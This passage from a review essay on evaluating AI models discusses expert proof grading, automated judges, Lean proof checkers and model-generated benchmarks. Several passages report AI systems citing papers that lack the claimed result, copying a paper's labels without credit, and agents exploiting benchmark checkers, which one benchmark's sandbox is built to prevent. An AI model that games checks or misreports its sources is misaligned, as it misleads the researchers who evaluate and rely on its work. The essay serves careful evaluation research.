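Refusals and apologies are also fairly easy to recognise. The studies provide good evidence that a model can apply a clear rule to a short text, but much less evidence about whether it can assess a consultant's report or a new proof.

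### Professional work and research mathematics

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Professionals also grade the results. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks and an automated grading service for them, so that other researchers can test a model without hiring experts from dozens of fields.

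Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best models of 2025 were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. Testing this claim means comparing a person's work with a model's. If an automated grader is biased towards the way models write, that bias favours the model every time, whereas some of it would cancel out in a comparison between two models.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses no model judge at all. For its second round, in June 2026, it collected ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published, and ran four AI systems on them. The systems produced 39 proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how 30 mathematicians graded them at a two-day meeting at Harvard:

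1. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each proof to two or three specialists in its field.
2. The specialists judged mainly whether the proof was correct, and also commented on its novelty, writing and citations.
3. Each recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.
4. The organisers read the reports and settled on one verdict per proof. The top two verdicts counted as a pass.

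The specialists separated minor from major revisions by asking whether another mathematician in the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. The test is sensible, but two competent people can answer it differently. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), in *Scientific American*, gives the best system's result as "six or seven" out of ten because some proofs were borderline. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

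The specialists reported that the proofs often treated routine steps in meticulous detail and skipped the difficult ones, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. One proof about weighted sums of random variables depended on a lemma that the specialists disproved with a counterexample. Several solutions to a geometry problem closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz. One of them copied the paper's labels T, B, D and H and cited other papers on the subject, but not Schwartz's. Another system solved a problem about random processes by a method that differed from the human solution and impressed the specialists. A judge that compared proofs with the human solution might well have marked that proof down.

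Expert grading at this level is expensive. If all 30 mathematicians worked both days, grading took about one and a half person-days per proof. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, that is roughly $1,200 per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proofs cost about $12 each to produce. First Proof paid the specialists modestly, in research funding. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI-written proofs is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

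The experts did not always agree with each other. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the reports into a test for automated proof checkers. It first discarded one system's proofs, which were full of errors, leaving roughly 30. It then discarded every proof on which the specialists disagreed, leaving 16. Some of the disagreements may have been slight, such as whether a proof was flawless or needed minor revisions. Even so, a program that matched one specialist perfectly would often have contradicted another.

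Thirty reviewers met again in October 2026 to grade a third round. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten new problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. This time the reviewers scored correctness, writing and the crediting of earlier work separately. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, which a single mark for correctness would not have shown. Wrong proofs could also receive negative marks, while a blank scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the penalty accounts for the effort of reading a wrong proof. It also warns against pooling the two rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

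In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), other researchers used a second language model to grade their own system on the third-round problems by comparing its stated results with the published answers. The paper calls these grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews". The method is quick and useful, but it would pass a proof that reaches a correct conclusion through a false lemma.

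### Judging research proposals

Unlike the correctness of a proof, the value of a research idea is a matter of judgement, and the people who judge it often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

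Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. After it, strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the label on 77% of them.

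The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Even the best score may not reflect skill, because the luckiest of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60%. One sign of real ability is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. The other 18 models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

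Baig and colleagues found two biases that help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on that. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

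The 77% overstates how well researchers agree about proposals in general, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people were confident and saw a large difference. The models judged the same easy pairs and still did much worse. A harder problem is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful research. Each label is one researcher's preference, so a model that disagreed with it might occasionally have been right. TASTE measures whether a model could stand in for these researchers, which the tested models cannot yet do.

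### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

In some parts of mathematics, software can grade without any judgement. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, taken from the collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

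*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a checking program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated conjecture, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes again when Lean's core program rechecks it from scratch. The model works in a separate environment, so it can't alter the checker or the conjecture. That prevents most of the exploits that agents have used on other benchmarks. In the first runs, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none.

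People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended meaning of the original problem. If a conjecture concerns all positive whole numbers and the Lean version accidentally includes zero, a model might disprove it in one line, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. Ordinary mathematical language can also be ambiguous. One Erdős problem refers to the "density" of a set of numbers. An earlier AI system disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

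Google DeepMind's public library of formal conjectures already had statements for 50 of the 68 problems. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, reviewed each of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still warned that errors might remain because the benchmark's makers are not Lean experts, and said that Epoch was looking for more reviewers.

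This is still a much better use of experts than grading proofs one at a time. They check 68 short statements once, and those statements can then be used to test any model. First Proof has to assemble its mathematicians again for each new set of systems. But the checking can fall behind when many results arrive at once. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

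A proof checker also rejects good mathematics that nobody has translated into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model that found such a proof but couldn't formalise it within the budget would score zero. Scores on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore understate mathematical ability.

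The checker also can't determine whether a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about. The checker would still have accepted those solutions if they had been written in Lean.

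### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Most open-ended answers can't go through a proof checker, but experts can mark a small sample and use it to correct the judge. Suppose that a judge passes 80% of a model's 1,000 answers. Experts and the judge then both mark another 100 of its answers, drawn at random. The judge passes 82% of these and the experts pass 74%, so the judge is eight points too lenient. Subtracting this from its score on the 1,000 gives

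$$0.80 - (0.82 - 0.74) = 0.72$$

The experts' 74% is also a fair estimate, but it comes from only 100 answers. The judge passed a slightly higher share of those than of the 1,000, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average. The corrected figure adjusts for that.

How much the judge's marks add depends on how often it disagrees with the experts. Suppose it passed 10 answers that they failed and failed 2 that they passed. The 95% interval around the corrected 72% is then about 7.1 points either way, compared with 8.6 using the experts' marks alone. Without the judge, the experts would have had to mark about 148 answers to be equally precise, so its more than a thousand marks saved them from marking about 48.

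A judge may be more lenient with one model than with another, so each new model needs its own expert labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's two error rates, as Rogan and Gladen's correction does, but can also let them vary by kind of output, since a judge may be reliable on some kinds and not on others.

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt have proved a limit on what such methods can save. If the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers are, then no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even if the judge's marks are free and unlimited. For a judge that simply passes or fails each answer, the reasoning is short:

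1. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right. A judge that passed everything would be correct with probability *p*.
2. A judge that is no more accurate than this gains nothing by failing answers. At least half of the answers it fails must therefore be right.
3. Assume that the answers it passes are right at least as often as those it fails. In both groups, the share *r* of right answers is then at least one half.
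4. The number of expert labels needed is proportional to the variance of the marks. Without the judge, this is *p*(1 − *p*). With it, only the variance within each group counts, which is *r*(1 − *r*). Since *r* is at least one half, this is at least (1 − *r*)/2.
5. Averaged over both groups, the remaining variance is at least (1 − *p*)/2. The share of expert labels still needed is therefore at least

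$$\frac{(1-p)/2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2p} \geq \frac{1}{2}$$

When a model is right 90% of the time and its judge is also 90% accurate, experts still have to provide at least 56% of the labels. That minimum applies to the best kind of judge at that accuracy, which rejects 20% of the answers, including all the wrong ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so the experts learn little from them. An equally accurate judge that erred only by being lenient would pass every answer and save no labels.

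Marking is often easier than answering, and a judge with a good reference answer may be far more accurate than the model it grades, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. It does apply when a new model is better than any available judge and nobody has an answer key, which is when developers would most like to avoid paying experts. Even a judge more accurate than the model doesn't guarantee large savings. The judge in the earlier example agrees with the experts on 88% of answers, while the model is right on only 74%, yet even an unlimited number of the judge's marks would save just 45% of the expert labels.

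### Letting people write the criteria

Dietz proposes that experts decide what a good answer must contain before grading starts, and that the model only check whether each response contains it. The two more common arrangements have well-known faults. People who check a model's verdicts tend to adopt them. People who grade alone by giving each long response a single score find the work tiring, and their standards drift.

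Researchers who study search engines have used a version of this method for about two decades. They call each required piece of information a nugget, and they used to pay people to look for the nuggets in every response, which was slow. In Dietz's prototype, people choose the nuggets and a model does the looking:

1. An expert reads responses from several systems, in random order and without names, and highlights or notes down what matters. In Dietz's example, the topic is the growing demand for avocados, and the expert notes that it has attracted criminal groups in Mexico.
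2. The expert labels each point as something a response must have, should have or should avoid.
3. The model rewrites the note as a clear question, such as how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording, and the model may not add points of its own.
4. The model shows which passages in the responses would count as a match. If the wording is too narrow or too broad, the expert changes it.
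5. The model grades every response against every point, and the expert checks whether the resulting ranking makes sense.

The main advantage is that people can trace a disputed score. If a response loses marks for leaving out the criminal groups, anyone can look up who added that requirement and which passage the model failed to match. A judge's single overall score doesn't give them anything that specific to check. The expert's work can also be reused for new models, as the formal statements in FrontierMath Erdős can.

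Dietz describes the design but reports no experiment comparing it with other ways of grading, so its accuracy is unknown. An expert who takes ideas from existing responses may overlook something important that all of them left out. In the last step, the expert can change the weights after seeing the ranking, and might keep adjusting them until a favourite system wins, though hiding the systems' names would help. The method suits a report on the avocado trade, which is largely a collection of facts that a model can look for one by one. It suits proofs less well. The proof with the false lemma might have matched every expected step, and it took a specialist to find that one step was false.

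## What is lost when a model writes the questions?

Under Dietz's proposal, an expert still decides what a good answer must contain. In many recent benchmarks, a model writes even the questions, starting from documents, existing items or public code, and people check some of the output or none of it.

### Where generated items come from

Some projects turn documents into questions. For *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) collected 38,104 facts about wine from government registries, journals and Wikipedia. Five models and a set of templates turned them into multiple-choice questions, and nine automated checks screened each one. Nobody read all 3,266 questions, but three people with wine qualifications rated a sample of 50 per release, and Khudov used their ratings to decide which automated checks to trust.

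Other projects vary an existing item, for instance by editing a passage so that the right answer changes. This tests whether a model has understood the passage or is relying on familiar wording.

Coding tasks can come straight from public repositories, as those in SWE-bench did. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) automates the collection and has gathered more than 32,000 tasks from over 3,600 repositories in 20 programming languages. *RepoLaunch* (2026) produced 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories, using a language model to discard unreliable task descriptions, which developers did by hand for SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Nexus*, by Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026), agents choose existing tests, trace which functions the tests run, and write a specification for those functions. This process is fully automatic and doesn't rely on past bug reports. All these tasks can have the same kinds of faulty tests as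 SWE-bench.

An agent can also discover tasks through trial and error. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) connected agents to 121 live software services, gave them goals that a model had invented, and turned the successful runs into tasks. People were involved mainly afterwards, when annotators reviewed one model's results on all 750 tasks used in the study. They judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. These errors do less harm than they would in a benchmark that scores final answers, because *DynamicMCPBench* scores only the agent's actions.

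### Remaking two reading tests

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) is the most careful comparison with human writing. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to remake parts of two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages: CondaQA, which tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities.

In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man called Parsons owns except a guitar and a car. The question is whether Parsons could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, only the car survives, so the answer changes. Two other edits reword the negation or remove it. The original passage and its three edits form a bundle. A model that understands the negation should answer the question correctly for all four passages.

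GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the original crowd workers' instructions, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts that split the task into steps. The model wrote eight candidate questions for each passage, and further model calls filtered them. After each major revision of a prompt, one of the researchers checked 16 outputs against the original guidelines, and then checked 100 or more from the best version. Of the final questions, 72.8% were valid for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% on its 16 trial outputs, so a check that small proves little. Edits that reworded or removed a negation were mostly valid, but those that added a reasoning step to a DROP question often weren't. The same researcher judged 421 questions and 926 edits in total.

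Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared generated items with human ones, choosing whichever followed the guidelines better. On CondaQA questions, they preferred the generated one in 11 of 31 pairs and the human one in 10, and the other 10 were ties. They more often preferred the generated version for rewordings and the human version for added reasoning steps. Gill and colleagues conclude that people generally preferred the generated edits, based partly on a second count limited to generated items that both the annotator and the researcher considered valid. That count excludes invalid generated items but not invalid human ones, so it favours the model.

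To compare difficulty, the researchers tested five models on both versions. CondaQA scores are accuracy on the unedited passages, and DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
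| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier for every model, by an average of about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. However, the sample of human-written DROP questions was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample, but 83.1 on 1,000 other questions from the original DROP test and 84.8 on the generated ones. For that model, the generated questions were therefore about as hard as ordinary DROP questions. Even ordinary DROP questions had been selected for difficulty, because their writers could submit only questions that an older model failed to answer.

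The CondaQA gap is smaller but probably more reliable. Human questions averaged 27 words and generated ones 18, which fits Gill and colleagues' impression that people wrote more elaborate questions. Their screening may have widened the gap, though. They kept a generated question only if at least two of three crowd workers gave the same answer, which would remove some difficult questions along with the ambiguous ones. The gap also mostly disappears on whole bundles, with the models getting an average of 42% of human bundles and 44% of generated ones entirely right. Llama did much worse on the generated ones.

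GPT-4o ranked last on the human CondaQA questions but first on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues warn against using generated tests even to compare models. With only 59 generated questions, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so some of this change in ranking may be due to chance. The order of the five models didn't change on DROP.

Gill and colleagues estimate that generation costs orders of magnitude less than crowdsourcing. But they still needed people to check the results, and paid $256 for the preference study and $1,744 for 1,242 crowd-worker answers, about $1.40 each.

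### Do generated benchmarks preserve rankings?

In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the whole job of building a benchmark. Five agents each had 16 hours to make a cheap substitute for SWE-bench Verified and another 16 for Terminal-Bench 2.1, aiming for 50 new tasks in each. The agents could see how seven models had performed on the original benchmark and test their drafts on those models. The researchers then ran the finished benchmarks on these seven models and three others that the agents had not seen.

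A substitute agreed with the original on a pair of models if it put the same one ahead. Guessing would agree on half the pairs. The ten substitutes agreed on between 41% and 69% of pairs, with an average of 53%, and five did worse than guessing. The best was Claude Opus 4.7's version of Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench Verified agreed on 70% of pairs when the agent had seen both models, but on only 14% of pairs that included an unseen model, so the agent had probably fitted its tasks to the models it knew. In six of the ten substitutes, the scores were less than half as spread out as in the original.

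This was harder than writing more tasks of the same kind, because the substitutes had to predict the results of long agent runs from tests that took far fewer resources to run. The original rankings are also imperfect. The published figures imply that SWE-bench Verified scores were tied within three of the 45 pairs, and they may have been close in others.

*BenchBench* had models write questions from summaries of existing benchmarks rather than from the benchmarks' own questions, producing 16,669 questions in nine sets. The sets varied sharply in how well they preserved a reference ranking. Many questions were also too easy to separate models. In the English computer science set, a panel of twelve models answered 85% to 91% of each writer's questions correctly. Making questions look harder doesn't necessarily help, since the models that wrote more broken questions also tended to write questions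 that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones.

Generated benchmarks can be hard. On DynamicMCPBench, 31% of the tasks were solved by no model and only 2% by every model. But faulty items tend to be concentrated among those that no model solves, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam. Khudov examined 97 wine questions that all 16 tested systems had missed, and removed 54 as defective and another nine as doubtful. Kamiński and colleagues found 104 tasks whose own reference run didn't consistently meet the scoring requirements, and these were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model.

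The most favourable results come from *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a code completion test with 1,800 items. Models from three companies wrote the items, and two experienced reviewers checked each one. Model rankings based on each writer's items alone were very similar, with correlations of at least 0.91. This is good evidence that the choice of writer hardly affected the rankings, though a test written by a person could still have ranked the models differently. The reviewers' most common reasons for rejecting an item were that the code was oversimplified or "textbook-perfect" (32%) and that it wasn't complex enough (28%). Human review may have prevented the loss of difficulty that Gill and colleagues found.

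### Do models do better on their own questions?

The usual test subtracts a model's score on questions by other companies' models from its score on questions by its own company's.

| Benchmark | Own-family advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OenoBench | Anthropic +9 to +10, OpenAI about 0, Google −6 to −10 |
| BenchBench, English computer science | From +2.6 (GPT) to −9.1 (Claude) |
| DynamicMCPBench | +0.5 on average, but +25.5 for GLM-5.1 and +28.2 for GPT-5.4 mini |

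These differences are hard to interpret because the questions differ too. If one company's model writes easy questions, its family will seem to have an advantage even if those questions are just as easy for every other model. On OenoBench, Google's questions were harder for all models, which explains Google's negative figure. Anthropic's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, so that advantage looks real. Kumarappan and colleagues controlled for such differences and found no significant family effect on DevBench. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), in which four model families generated a test of spotting anomalies in text, also found almost no effect.

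Even a large advantage may not change a ranking much if models from several families write the tasks. Kamiński and colleagues recalculated their ranking without each model's own-family tasks, and it barely changed, though GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third. When a single model writes everything, the main concern is that model's own rank. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, compared versions written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Using a model as the writer affected that model's own rank, but the other models' ranks hardly moved.

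The bias is worse when one model both writes the test and grades it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four less common languages, such as Aymara and Bemba, and graded all three models' translations into English. Overall, each ranked itself first. Independent software also graded the translations, to separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of grading. With the software grading, a model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model also graded, it ranked 0.26 to 0.55 places higher.

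Xu and colleagues trace much of the writing bias to repetitive text. Models reused a few stock patterns in languages they were weak in, and each translated its own patterns better than other models did. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias. In a separate test of open-ended answers in English and Korean, the bias nearly disappeared for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high.

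A designer can also give the model that writes the questions less freedom. *SOMA* (2026), which tests understanding of body movement in video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash only to fill in fixed question templates. It used rules to derive the right and wrong options from existing annotations.

### When paid annotators use models

A benchmark can also lose its human contribution without its makers knowing. Crowd workers usually earn a fixed sum per task, so they can earn more by using a chatbot to finish each task faster. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested for this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and used a classifier to detect machine-written text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

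That range was measured early in the history of chatbots and on only one task, summarising, which they do easily. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that it may not apply to other work. A later paper, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), studied how to stop the practice. The 2023 range is therefore weak evidence about annotators today, who have much better models and may face stricter controls.

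Still, it shows how much damage hidden use could do. Suppose that three workers label each item, that each uses the same model with probability *q*, and that they decide independently. The model then supplies at least two of the three labels with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

This is 25% if *q* = 0.33 and 44% if *q* = 0.46. On those items a majority vote would record the model's answer. Higher agreement between workers would help hide this. Screening workers with questions whose answers are known, as Gill and colleagues did, catches careless workers but not those who paste every question into a good model. A human baseline would have the same problem, since it would partly compare models with themselves.

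### What would better models fix?

Generation has advantages. No team of experts could write 32,000 coding tasks by hand. Automatic collection can keep up with new code: RepoLaunch's tasks include changes from July and August 2026, which a model trained before then can't have memorised. A generator can also vary one feature at a time or fill every category equally. DynamicMCPBench, which has 50 tasks in each of 15 categories, could show that success fell from 39% on tasks needing one or two steps to 13% on those needing five or more.

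Better models should reduce the number of invalid items. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had five models generate customer-service tasks from airline and retail policies, and model judges generally rated the stronger models' tasks higher. Common faults in the airline tasks included invented steps and forbidden actions in the description of what the agent should do, mistakes a more careful writer would avoid. Progress may be uneven, since BenchBench found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between how well models answer questions and how well they write them.

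Models are less dependable when they judge whether a benchmark is good. A panel of three models judged about 83% of a sample of Khudov's wine questions answerable from general knowledge, while the human figure was about 12%. The panel probably counted what the models could answer as general knowledge. Koren and colleagues also had model judges rate τ³-bench, a hand-made test of customer-service agents, and it scored close to benchmarks written by very small models. One reason is that τ³-bench usually specifies only the correct outcome, while the generated tasks spell out each step. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two model judges ranked generated mathematics and physics problems above those in Humanity's Last Exam for clarity and depth. The ranking may be partly right, because that exam contains many faults, but it may also reflect a bias towards the way models write.

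A model that writes better questions still needs a reason to ask one rather than another. For DevBench, three researchers labelled 3,000 code suggestions from a sample weighted towards ones that programmers had rejected or heavily edited, and built the categories around what had gone wrong. A model could probably do much of that labelling now, but it would still need the record of what programmers did to know where they were having trouble. Tasks from GitHub issues also start with something a user wanted. Most of SWE-Nexus's tasks instead combine several functions chosen by agents, possibly in combinations that nobody ever wanted.

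The agents in EvalBuilder didn't have to decide what was worth measuring, because they had an existing benchmark to imitate. A stronger agent would presumably match the ranking on SWE-bench Verified more closely. It would also reproduce the effects of the faulty tests that OpenAI's engineers found in that benchmark, since it is told to treat the ranking as the truth.
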